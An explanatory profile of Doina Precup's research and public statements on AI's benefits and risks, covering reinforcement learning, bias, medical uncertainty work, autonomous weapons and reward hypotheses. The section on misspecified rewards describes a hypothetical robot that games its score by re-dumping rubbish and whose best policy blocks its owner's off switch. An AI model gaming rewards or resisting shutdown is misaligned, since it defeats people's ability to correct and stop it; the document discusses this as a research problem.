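# Doina Precup's public views on responsible AI and the risks of advanced AI

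## Who is Doina Precup, and what does she work on?

Doina Precup is a Romanian computer scientist who lives in Montreal and works on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores for the results of its actions. She teaches at McGill University, belongs to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and heads the Montreal office of Google DeepMind, an AI research company. She has sometimes spoken about responsible AI, which means building and using AI so that it is fair and safe and benefits the people it affects. Her views on the risks of advanced AI are of particular interest because many of the worries concern agents that act to raise a score, which are the systems she studies.

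### Career and posts

Precup left Romania in 1995 for graduate study at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto were teaching a course there from the draft of their reinforcement learning textbook, and she told RE•WORK, a company that runs AI conferences, that she "was hooked after that". Sutton supervised her doctorate, which she completed with the dissertation *Temporal abstraction in reinforcement learning* (2000). McGill hired her the same year.

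DeepMind chose her to lead its new Montreal lab in the autumn of 2017. In McGill University's announcement (*Doina Precup to head DeepMind's new AI lab*, McGill Reporter), she described the company's mission, "solving intelligence", as "perfectly aligned with my own research work and goals". She kept her McGill professorship and has since divided her time between the two.

She still held these posts in late October 2026, when Mila's directory listed her as a core academic member, an associate professor at McGill and the head of Google DeepMind's Montreal office. Mila gives her DeepMind title as research team leader, while her McGill page and the Gairdner Foundation's speaker profile give it as "Research Director". She also holds a research chair from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which says it appointed her in 2018 and renewed the chair in 2023. Some biographies still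 list her as an associate dean at McGill, but by her own account she left that office in 2017.

### Reinforcement learning

In 2017 Precup explained her field in plain words in McGill University's *Q&A with Doina Precup*: programs learn "by doing experiments and receiving feedback from their environment on those experiments". The formal version appears in the first pages of her best-known paper, Sutton, Precup and Singh's *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task in which each choice affects what comes next.)

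An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and responds to what happens next. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible.

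Rewards that come later usually count for less. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at the next three steps, the value of a state under a given policy is the expected sum

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a point on the next step is worth 1, a point on the step after that 0.9, and a point on the eleventh step about 0.35. The same sum has a shorter form: the value of a state equals the reward expected on the next step plus γ times the value of the state that follows. This relation, the Bellman equation, lets a program work backwards from the places where reward occurs and fill in the value of everywhere else. Once it has the best achievable values, a best policy is easy to read off, since in each state the agent need only take an action that leads to the highest value.

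The equations take the reward as given and describe how to maximize it. They have no term for whether the reward measures anything a person wants.

### Temporal abstraction

Unlike people, an agent in standard reinforcement learning plans one small step at a time. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a traveller deciding whether to visit a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, then whether to call a taxi. Carrying out these choices involves much smaller steps, such as the muscle movements that lift the telephone receiver. Temporal abstraction lets an agent reason at several of these time scales at once, so that it can plan with extended courses of action as well as single steps.

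They do this with options. An option has a policy to follow while it runs, a condition for stopping, and a set of states in which it may start. For an option called open-the-door, the policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it. The option stops when the door is open, and it can start only where there is a door. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step, so existing planning and learning methods need little change to work with options.

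The paper's main illustration is a grid of cells divided into four rooms, with hallways between them. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move succeeds with probability 2/3 and otherwise sends the agent in one of the other three directions. The researchers added eight options, two per room, that each take the agent from anywhere in the room to one of its two exits. They then put the goal in a hallway and computed the value of every cell in repeated rounds. With single moves, correct values spread outward by one cell per round, and after two rounds most of the grid still had its starting value of zero. With the hallway options, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds, and the agent had a complete, optimal policy.

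That case was favourable, as the authors point out, because the goal lay exactly where some of the options ended. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never reach it, but a mixture of options and single moves gave a close approximation everywhere by the fourth round. They also warn that using options indiscriminately can slow planning.

The paper also shows that an agent does better if it can "interrupt" an option midway whenever switching to something else has a higher value than carrying on. The agent interrupts the option to get more reward, so the result has nothing to do with the safety question of whether a person can stop the agent.

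The journal *Artificial Intelligence* gave the work its Classic Paper award in 2019, and the idea still shapes how Precup describes her aims. On her undated personal site, *Doina Precup*, she writes that she wants to use reinforcement learning to build "general-purpose AI agents" that learn the right level of abstraction for themselves.

Sutton and colleagues note that adding options to single actions does not change the highest score an agent can achieve, because it can do just as well without them. Options can, however, change how quickly the agent finds a good plan. An agent with a badly chosen reward may therefore arrive sooner at behaviour that nobody wanted.

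### When the reward is wrong

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point for each item it collects from the floor, and there are ten items. It earns 10 points for collecting them all once, but 20 if it then tips out its bin and collects them again. The second policy leaves the floor no cleaner, but a method that works as intended will select it because it earns more points. Researchers call this problem reward misspecification, meaning that behaviour the designers did not want can maximise the reward.

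Discounting does not solve the problem. If each collection takes one step, tipping out the bin takes one more, and γ is 0.9, honest cleaning is worth about 6.5 and the cheat about 8.6. A designer could deduct a point for every item the robot drops, which lowers the cheat's value to about 5.1 and makes honest cleaning the better policy. But that fix depends on someone having thought of dumping in advance, and a more capable robot has more ways to score than its designer is likely to list. Temporal abstraction also shortens the cheat from a sequence of 21 actions to a plan of three choices, if the robot has one option for clearing the room and another for emptying the bin.

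People can often fix a misspecified reward. If the owner sees the robot tipping rubbish on the carpet, they can switch it off and rewrite the scoring rule. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio lists it with other dangers of AI, including fraud, disinformation and surveillance, in University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024).

The robot example shows how the two might connect. In the 1999 formalism, a task ends in a terminal state, which can be treated as a state that repeats forever with zero reward. Being switched off is such a state for the robot. If its owner is about to switch it off after the first ten items, the robot would miss ten more points. If it can block the switch while losing fewer than ten points, the highest-scoring policy does so, leaving discounting aside. This result describes an ideal policy and doesn't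 predict what real machines will do. A real robot would need to have such an action available, and would need enough experience, or a good enough model of its surroundings, to connect the action with the points. A researcher can therefore accept every equation in Precup's papers and still think loss of control is likely, remote or badly framed.

### What the public record consists of

The evidence for her views therefore has to come from what she has said and signed, and it is limited and uneven. Most of her easily found remarks about AI and society date from 2017.

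Several of them come from short interviews, which are the most direct evidence when they give her own words. The McGill Q&A quotes her throughout, but it covers the new lab, her students and the Montreal AI scene. RE•WORK's 2017 article about its podcast with her mixes quotation and summary. For instance, it calls temporal abstraction "her biggest success", but that phrase is the interviewer's. The article quotes Precup making a milder remark, that "we now have very good methods for constructing abstractions" from data. Such a paraphrase is fair evidence of the subject she discussed, but weaker evidence of how strongly she put it.

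RE•WORK used the same 2017 conversation for a second article in 2019, and the recording, RE•WORK's *Sci-fi to AI* (2019), has an upload date of May 2019. Because all of this material comes from one conversation of thirteen and a half minutes, the later dates aren't evidence that Precup held the same view for two years.

Conference sessions can be more informative, because other speakers may press Precup on a point. But a programme or advance notice shows little more than that she agreed to appear and on what subject. For example, RE•WORK's 2019 article announces a talk on "her most recent work" at its Montreal summit and suggests it will cover her fundamental research in reinforcement learning at DeepMind.

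Precup's clearest political act on the record is an open letter of 2 November 2017 to Canada's prime minister about autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. She wrote the letter, Kerr, Bengio and colleagues' *Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada* (2017), with four others, and more than 200 members of the Canadian research community supported it, according to the University of Ottawa's *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada*. Co-writing a letter is a stronger commitment than signing it alongside hundreds of others, although a joint text doesn't show who proposed which sentence or what each author would have written alone. Precup appears under her McGill chair, with no mention of DeepMind, which had announced her appointment only weeks earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, another of the five authors, appears with his Google title.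 It would be wrong to read the letter as DeepMind's position.

Her later and longer appearances are mostly technical. TWIML AI's *Hierarchical and Continual RL with Doina Precup* (2022) covers agents that learn abstractions over time and the problem of specifying rewards, and McGill AI Podcast's *Doina Precup* (2023) covers similar topics in 69 minutes. Both are good evidence of what she thinks reinforcement learning can achieve, and any remarks about risk in them would be useful for being recent. One exception is insideHPC's *AI4Good Lab Empowers Women in Computer Science* (2020), which is about a training programme she co-founded.

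Nearly all of Precup's research papers have co-authors. The papers commit her to definitions, results and sometimes a broad hypothesis, as in *Reward is Enough* (2021), but they are a poor guide to her opinions on policy. Single words in them can also mislead. For example, *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, one of the recent papers in her Mila entry, mentions "safety concerns" in its abstract. This refers to the risk that a planning agent may pursue a target it can never reach, not the risk that people lose the ability to stop the agent.

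Precup also works for Google DeepMind, which builds advanced AI. When Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair in August 2026, he wrote that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) felt "close at hand", as 9to5Google reported in *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, promised to "double down on our Gemini models, frontier AI research" and products, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). Precup's own endorsement of the company's mission is nine years old, from the day DeepMind announced her job.

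The post gives her close knowledge of how such systems work and a professional stake in their success, but it may also make her more careful in public. This makes any silence about a particular danger especially hard to interpret. She may think the danger is unimportant, prefer to leave it to colleagues, or have been asked about Montreal instead.

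## What has she said about AI's benefits and harms to society?

Precup has spoken about AI's effects on society mostly in short interviews between 2017 and 2020. Statements dated 2023 to 2026 on health, bias, jobs, weapons or representation are hard to find in English or French. Her recent appearances are technical. In *Continual reinforcement learning*, from July 2026, Precup (2026) discussed how agents can keep learning as their surroundings change.

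Precup's most recent known concern about AI and society is who gets to build it. The closest thing to a current statement is on her personal site, which is undated but was online in December 2025. She writes there that she wants to help "ensure that AI is developed in an equitable and inclusive way", and she names two teaching programmes she co-founded for that purpose: the AI4Good Lab, which trains women in machine learning, and a summer school that brings the subject to more people in Eastern Europe.

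### Representation and the AI4Good Lab

Precup traces this concern to her move abroad. Her high school in Romania specialised in computing and had as many girls as boys, she told RE-WORK in 2017. She found the proportion of girls in computing in the United States "quite shocking" and was still trying to work out the cause. According to insideHPC, she saw female students at McGill hesitate to speak up or to pursue graduate study. In 2017 she started the lab with her friend Angelique Mannella, a consultant who also worked at Amazon.

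Davidson (2019), in *How Canada is supporting the next generation of women AI leaders*, gives the fullest version of Precup's reasoning. Women then made up 14% of Canada's AI researchers. Precup said AI would change how society lives and works, so "everyone should have a voice at the table" when people discuss algorithms and their uses. Her argument is about who should take part in decisions, and it would hold even if mixed teams didn't build better software. Mannella went further and said that diverse talent "will 100 per cent contribute to better technology", which needs its own evidence.

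The lab is a seven-week course of lectures, workshops and projects. In 2019 it had 30 places, and the organisers rated nearly 200 applications exceptional. Past participants had used machine learning to look for disease in MRI scans and reinforcement learning to improve energy delivery. One 2018 participant, Carolyne Pelletier, later co-founded Biasly, a tool that detects gender bias in text. Her team found no suitable training data, so they built their own dataset.

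The course now runs each summer in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton, and admits gender-diverse people as well as women, according to Mila's *AI4Good Lab*. Precup has also argued for other ways into the field. In an undated interview with Business Insider, she said the research "pipeline just is not big enough" and described women who took an introductory computing class at McGill, liked it and switched to a joint degree. A course this size can change individual careers more easily than it can move a national percentage. The application figures show strong demand, but some of these women would probably have entered AI anyway.

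### Biased data, biased models

Precup made her clearest remark about a harm from ordinary AI systems at a Montreal conference in November 2017. She said that if an algorithm sees data biased by gender, race or economic status, it "is going to ingest that and result in a biased model" (McGill University, *Montreal conference addresses problematic artificial intelligence issues*, 2017).

Suppose, for example, that a firm's records cover 1,000 men and 1,000 women, all equally qualified, and that the firm hired 400 of the men and 200 of the women. A model is trained on these records to predict who gets hired. If it has access to each applicant's gender, its most accurate prediction is a 40% chance of being hired for a man and 20% for an equally qualified woman. The algorithm had no built-in bias toward men, so this gap comes from the records.

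The model can also widen the gap. If the firm ranks a similar group of 2,000 applicants by predicted score and interviews the top 500, all 500 will be men, although women made up a third of past hires.

Deleting the gender column helps less than one might expect. Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women mention a certain sport on their CVs, and the sport had no effect on past hiring. The firm hired 360 (36%) of the 1,000 people who mention it, 800 men and 200 women, and 24% of everyone else. A model trained without the gender column will therefore learn to favour the sport, and if the firm interviews the 1,000 applicants who mention it, 800 will be men.

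Testing the model on more records from the same firm won't reveal the problem, because those records contain the same preference, so the model will look accurate. Somebody has to know that the applicants were equally qualified and decide that the gap is a fault. This is one practical reason to want a wider range of people at the table Precup describes, since people who lose out from a gap may be quicker to ask about it. But a mixed team will still get the same model if it trains on the same records without asking about the gap.

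Data is also only one source of bias. A firm could keep perfectly accurate records and still disadvantage mothers by choosing to predict which applicants will go longest without a career break. Precup's single sentence doesn't address such choices, but that isn't enough to conclude that she overlooks them. McGill University's *McGill participates in newly-launched coalition for responsible AI* lists her among the participants in the coalition, which she joined in December 2018. Her membership shows an interest in responsible AI but does not commit her to a particular rule or remedy.

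### Hopes for science and health

In her October 2017 interview with McGill University, given as she took up her post at DeepMind, Precup described the hope that scientists could one day use general-purpose learning methods to gain insights in work ranging "from superconductor material design to drug discovery". She presented this as part of DeepMind's mission. She gave no timetable and did not describe AI doing the science alone.

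The RE-WORK interview also lists health care, education, the analysis of government data and "future cities". It quotes only the phrase "areas that have a social impact" from her on this subject, so the list is weaker evidence of her priorities than the McGill interview. She was more specific a few months later, when McCabe (2018), in *Rise of the machines*, asked about her work. She said that reinforcement learning combined with deep learning, which uses many-layered artificial neural networks, already had applications in patient monitoring, the design of drug treatments and the control of power plants.

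She also described two medical projects of her own, one of which concerned premature babies on ventilators. If doctors remove the breathing tube too soon, they have to put it back, which is unpleasant for the baby, but leaving it in too long carries other risks. Precup and researchers at the McGill University Health Centre were collecting heart, breathing and chart data to predict how likely a baby was to manage without the tube.

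The other project used brain scans to track multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system attacks the nervous system. It led to a study that gives a detailed example of what she hopes for in health care.

### A study of when a model is unsure

MS leaves damaged patches, called lesions, that show up on MRI scans. Doctors and drug trials count them because a change in the number can mean the disease is active. Some lesions cover only three to five voxels, the small blocks that make up a 3D scan, and are easy to miss. A standard neural network labels each voxel as lesion or healthy tissue without reliably showing which labels are doubtful. The study's first author, Tanya Nair, said this was one reason medicine had been slow to adopt such networks, in RSIP Vision's *MICCAI 2018 Daily* (2018).

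In *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection*, Nair, Precup and colleagues (2018) used a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, normally only during training. The researchers left it on afterwards and ran each scan through the network ten times, with different parts switched off each time. They averaged the ten results to get a prediction and also used them to estimate how uncertain it was.

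They compared four measures of uncertainty. The difference between two of them, entropy and mutual information, is easiest to see in a single voxel:

- If all ten runs give a 50% chance of a lesion, the average is 50% and the entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit. The runs agree that the image is ambiguous.
- If five runs give 95% and five give 5%, the average and its entropy are the same as before, but now the runs contradict one another.

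Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the separate runs. It is 0 in the first case and about 0.71 bits in the second, so it picks out uncertainty that comes from the network itself. The other two measures were the variance between runs and a variance that the network learned to predict.

The data came from a clinical trial with 1,064 patients, who had yearly scans over two years. The team trained the network on 2,182 scans, tuned it on 251 and tested it on another 251. The reference answers were lesion outlines that an automated method produced and experts corrected by hand.

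Setting aside the 2% of lesions with the highest uncertainty improved detection among the rest. The benefit came from small lesions of 3 to 10 voxels, which made up 40% of the total and accounted for most of the detection errors. This filter made results slightly worse for medium and large lesions, because the network made few mistakes on them and the filter removed real lesions. The choice of uncertainty measure mattered little because all four tended to rank the lesions in the same order.

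Some of this pattern results from the scoring method. Nair and colleagues scored each lesion by adding up the logarithms of its voxels' uncertainties, so a lower score means more certainty. If every voxel has an uncertainty of 0.1, a lesion of 5 voxels scores about −12 and one of 50 voxels about −115, so the score depends partly on size. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that a large lesion does contain more evidence that it is real.

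Better results on the remaining lesions also don't help a patient if nobody checks the ones the filter removed. Suppose the network marks 100 lesions and the filter picks out two, one of which is real. Deleting both would lose the real lesion, while sending both to a radiologist would keep it and take a little time. A model could therefore be more useful if it flags the cases it is unsure about. The authors suggest this use, but they did not test whether radiologists did better with the flags.

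The study is eight years old, and research has advanced since then. *Structural-Based Uncertainty in Deep Learning Across Anatomical Scales* (2023) extended the approach to whole patients, with a score that tracked the quality of the lesion outlines more closely than earlier ways of combining voxel scores. Monte Carlo dropout is still used. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) compares it on brain tumours with ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks. Other McGill researchers are making uncertainty estimates more efficient. In one experiment, their method needed about 33 times fewer parameters (the numbers a network learns) than a common alternative, according to McGill University's *McGill researchers develop a more efficient way to identify when AI responses* (August 2026).

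Outlining lesions is now the most clinically mature use of AI in MS, according to the May 2026 review *Mechanistic Insights into the Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. The best systems match or come close to expert radiologists on established benchmarks. Finding new lesions is harder, and one system that the review singles out as an advance scored only 48.1% on F1, which accounts for both missed lesions and false alarms.

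There is also some evidence that AI helps the people who read the scans. In *Evaluation of a deep learning segmentation tool to help detect spinal cord lesions* (2025), readers found 74.5% of lesions with the tool and 69.9% without it, with no significant change in precision. Thirteen of the 20 readers said they would like such a system in their own practice. *Evaluation of two AI techniques for the detection of new T2/FLAIR lesions* (2025) also found better detection with AI, but its 35 patients had only 21 new lesions in total. The AI-assisted readings also took place in a controlled setting without the time pressure of daily work, so results may be worse on a busy ward. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) still describes the lack of well-calibrated trust as a central barrier to clinical use, much as Nair did in 2018.

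### Jobs

Precup's one known comment on employment is optimistic. She told RE-WORK in 2017 that AI is no different from any industrial revolution, and that some jobs will disappear and others will appear. She gave the example of carriage drivers, who feared for their work when cars arrived. Few of them remain, but "there are a lot of drivers!" She expected the jobs AI creates to be more interesting and creative.

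The comparison works because cars replaced horses but still needed drivers, so the people who had driven horses moved to a similar job. AI could take over the driving as well, along with many of the jobs a displaced driver might try next. Workers would then be in the position of the horses, for which the car created no new work. History is a poor guide here because earlier machines left people with a wide range of mental work that only they could do.

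The speed of the change adds to the difficulty. At a June event hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said that artificial general intelligence could have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution and come ten times as fast. If a change that once took 40 years takes four, most of the people it displaces will still be in mid-career. Even if the number of jobs eventually recovers, these people may not get the new jobs.

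Early evidence gives some support to both views. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied payroll records from the largest US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell 13% relative to less exposed work after generative AI came into wide use. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where AI tends to replace human work rather than assist it. The study controls for firm-wide shocks, but it is observational and its data end in mid-2025. It also can't show whether the new kinds of jobs Precup predicted will appear later.

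Her employer, Google DeepMind, now treats the question as open. Its DeepMind Institute has published an essay in which Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas weigh eleven policies for managing economic disruption from AI. Precup's carriage-driver remark is too old to show whether she would agree with them.

### Autonomous weapons

Precup took her firmest public position on weapons. In November 2017, she wrote a letter to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau with Ian Kerr, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton. It appears with a media kit in Kerr, Bengio and colleagues (2017), *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that autonomous weapons would allow wars on a greater scale than ever, "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". They also objected on principle, writing that weapons that choose and kill their targets without meaningful human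 control "sit on the wrong side of a clear moral line".

If a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, the first argument would be weaker, but the second would be unaffected. Kerr, a professor of law and ethics, took the stricter view in his own statement, saying that efficacy alone could never justify handing such decisions to machines. The letter objects only to the loss of human control over targets and lethal force, not to all military AI. It mentions the military among the existing users of AI, alongside medicine and education.

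The authors asked the government to announce Canada's support for a ban at a United Nations meeting in Geneva that month and to work with other states on a new international agreement. Canada would have been the 20th country to support a ban. Their model was the Ottawa Treaty against landmines, which Canada had initiated in 1996. The list of signatories later passed 650 names, but that figure isn't a count of AI experts because members of the public could also sign, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI experts urge for global ban on killer robots*.

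Precup's statement in the media kit is the best evidence of her personal view. She said that AI had "tremendous potential to be a force for good in society" and that researchers had a "moral obligation" to keep it developing in that direction and "prevent it from being mis-appropriated for harm". The danger she described was misuse by people, and she gave researchers some responsibility for what others do with their work.

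Canada moved towards the letter's position in December 2019, when Trudeau used a mandate letter to tell his foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have not concluded a treaty. In 2023 they asked the group of governmental experts, whose creation was welcomed in the 2017 letter, to work out elements of an international instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

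## Has she addressed the risks of highly capable agents?

Precup is not known to have said publicly whether AI could cause human extinction, escape human control or become superintelligent (far more capable than people), or whether the field is moving too fast. Her closest comment, made for the 2017 weapons letter, was about people misusing AI.

We can't tell from her silence whether she agrees or disagrees. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal and Mila, told Canadian MPs that for most of his time in the field extinction risk was "considered a taboo topic" and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. That could help explain why a researcher said nothing in 2015, but it is a weaker explanation for silence after 2023, when the head of her company signed a warning about extinction.

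### Open letters

Researchers and AI company staff have issued at least five prominent appeals since 2023 that Precup could have signed. The evidence on whether she did is best for the latest, *Pacing the Frontier*, from 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the public list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 267 anonymous entries and 867 names, and Precup's was not among the names.

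She could have signed anonymously or at a later date. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August. Among the first 1,134 were 191 Google employees, including Anca Dragan, who leads the company's work on AI safety and alignment, and Pablo Samuel Castro, whom Precup co-supervised as a doctoral student at McGill. So Google employees could sign, but most of the company's researchers did not.

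Even if Precup had signed, much about her views would have remained unclear. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, signed but commented that deliberate pacing "could do more harm than good" without proper care. He signed because he wanted any attempt at pacing to be planned in advance.

News reports and announcements of the four earlier appeals do not name Precup, but they mention only some of the signatories, so they leave open whether she signed:

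- In March 2023, signatories of a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mila (2023) announced that Bengio was among them.
- In April 2023, a group of executives and researchers urged Parliament to pass Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Hemmadi (2023), in *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa’s proposed AI law*, counted 78 signatories. Mila circulated the letter, but being a member of Mila isn't the same as signing.
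- In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, then Precup's chief executive, signed it.
- In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Futurism listed Bengio, Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among its backers.

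Bengio signed all four. They ask for different things, so signing one would not imply support for the others. For example, a researcher could want Canada to regulate biased hiring software and still think a ban on superintelligence is premature.

### *Reward is Enough*

Precup has written about highly capable agents, most directly in *Reward is Enough* (2021), a paper with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Richard Sutton. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward".

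Silver and colleagues start from a single reward and ask which abilities an agent would need to earn it, whereas researchers often give each ability its own objective, such as labelling pictures correctly for vision. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. To earn that one reward, the robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them and remember where they go. It would do better if it could also follow conversation, to predict the next mess, and had enough social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess.

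"Reward is enough" goes further and suggests that agents that learn by trial and error could acquire most or all of these abilities, so powerful reinforcement learning agents "could constitute a solution to artificial general intelligence". Its main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, rewarded only for the result. In the process, it learned openings, tactics and endgame play.

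AlphaZero is weak evidence about what reward can teach an agent in a kitchen, because a board game has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games against itself. Precup and her co-authors also offer no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need. Even if a reward called for language in principle, it could be a hopelessly slow way to learn it. The large language models that followed learned much of what they can do by predicting text, with reinforcement learning coming afterwards. Developers thus found another route to many of the same abilities, though this doesn't refute the hypothesis that reward would suffice.

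Silver and colleagues say little about which reward to choose. They note that a single number can combine several objectives or reflect an attitude to risk, and that people can supply rewards, such as a thumbs-up. They give no method for telling a safe reward from a dangerous one.

"Reward Is Enough" suggests that the choice of reward may not matter much for producing intelligence. It gives the example of an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this really well, the agent might need to understand tides, use vehicles, quarry new pebbles, persuade people to help or set up a company. The paper concludes that even an innocuous reward can demand broad intelligence in a world as complex as ours.

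The same example can serve as a warning, because the pebble agent's reward has no term for what people lose when it quarries their beach. If the hypothesis is right, a careless reward can produce a very capable agent, so an agent's intelligence doesn't guarantee that its goal is harmless. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue against general-purpose agents out of a similar worry. But Precup and her co-authors don't give this warning in the article, and someone who accepted it could still expect people to notice and correct bad rewards in time.

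### Is one number enough?

The best-known objection came from Peter Vamplew and colleagues in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). They accept the idea of agents that maximise reward, but argue that the reward cannot be a single number (a scalar) and that agents should keep a separate score for each objective. Otherwise, they write, there are "unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour".

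Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose a delivery robot can drive in three ways, each with a score out of 10 for speed and another for safety:

| Way of driving | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 |
| Barely moving | 0 | 10 |

The obvious way to combine speed and safety into one number is a weighted sum. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the three options are worth 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either the first or the last is always worth at least 5, so no choice of weights makes moderate driving the best option, even if every customer would prefer it.

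A designer can avoid this by rewarding the robot at the end of the trip with the lower of its two scores. Moderate driving then earns 4 and the extremes earn 0. This reward is still a single number, so the example counts against weighted sums but not against other scalar rewards.

Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger practical case. If the scores stay separate, people can see what the robot is trading away. The robot can also learn good policies for many trade-offs in advance, so its owner can switch between them without retraining it. With a single score, the designer has to choose the trade-off beforehand and may get it wrong. Neither approach helps with a harm that nobody thought to score. For example, a robot could do well on both speed and safety while parking across wheelchair ramps.

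The four authors are not known to have replied jointly. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), which Precup did not co-author, Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions that someone's preferences must meet before a scalar reward can represent them. The preferences must be consistent in several standard ways, and a further condition governs how rewards at different times combine. The dispute then becomes whether people's goals meet those conditions.

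Silver and Sutton addressed safety in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which they wrote without Precup or Singh. They accept that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They suggest a reward that adapts to feedback, so that a system making paperclips would change course at signs of human concern, well before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want. The approach also depends on people keeping the power to change the reward, which they would lack after a loss of control. Since Precup didn't write the essay, it doesn't supply the views on safety missing from her own record.

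### Tasks that no reward can capture

*Reward is Enough* assumes that a reward can represent the goal. In the same year, Precup, David Abel, Singh and others published *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which proves that there are goals no Markov reward can represent. A Markov reward depends on the present state and action but not on the history that led to them.

Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task a designer might have in mind: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the sequences of states and actions an agent might go through. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

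The simplest case needs only two states. Suppose a robot drives back and forth between Street A and Street B and can keep left or right on each. Its owner doesn't mind which side it uses as long as it is the same on both streets. Two of the four possible policies are therefore acceptable, left on both and right on both.

For both policies to be optimal, left and right must be equally good on Street A, since one policy uses left there and the other uses right. The same holds on Street B. Keeping left on A and right on B is therefore optimal too, so the reward can't rule out the mixed policies that the owner wants to forbid.

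Letting one acceptable policy score higher than the other doesn't help. "Left on both" must still beat "right on A, left on B". These policies differ only on Street A, so left must have a higher reward than right there. But "right on both" must also beat "left on A, right on B", which requires right to have a higher reward than left on Street A, and no reward can satisfy both conditions.

The problem disappears if the state includes the side the robot used last, because the owner can then give it a point each time it uses that side again. The owner could also reward only driving on the left, which would produce acceptable behaviour but would wrongly treat driving on the right as a mistake. The theorem therefore concerns what a reward can express for a given description of the world, and a richer description may remove the difficulty.

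The paper also gives algorithms that construct a suitable reward or show that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare each one with the policies that differ from it in a single state. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 59,049 policies, but each acceptable policy needs only 20 comparisons.

This efficiency requires the designer to know how every action affects the environment and to have already said which policies are acceptable. The owner of the cleaning robot could exclude the bin-emptying trick by leaving it off the list of acceptable policies, but nobody can write such a list for an agent that works across the whole economy.

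The two-street case also differs from reward misspecification, because no correct reward exists, whereas in misspecification the designer has chosen the wrong reward and a better one may exist. Abel and colleagues prove that such cases exist, but they don't estimate how often these cases matter in practice or how much harm they might do. Precup's part in the work is good evidence that she regards the gap between rewards and intentions as a serious research problem, but not that she expects a catastrophe.

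### Safety as predictability

A few years earlier, in 2018, Arushi Jain, Khimya Khetarpal and Precup published *Safe Option-Critic*, a paper on what they called safety. It builds on the option-critic, a 2017 method by Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup that lets an agent learn its own options (the extended courses of action described earlier) while it learns to earn reward.

Jain and colleagues define safe behaviour as avoiding states where the outcome of an action is highly uncertain. They measure this uncertainty with the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value an agent expected and the value suggested by what happened next. Large, erratic errors indicate that the agent can't predict the results of its actions. The method subtracts a penalty based on the size of these errors from the usual objective, and the designer sets the penalty's weight.

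Suppose one route always gives a reward of 10 and another gives 0 or 21 with equal probability. An ordinary agent prefers the second because its average reward is 10.5. Once the agent has learned that average, its prediction for the second route is always off by 10.5, and the square of that error is about 110. If the designer subtracts one hundredth of the squared error from the average, the risky route's value falls to about 9.4 and the agent takes the steady one.

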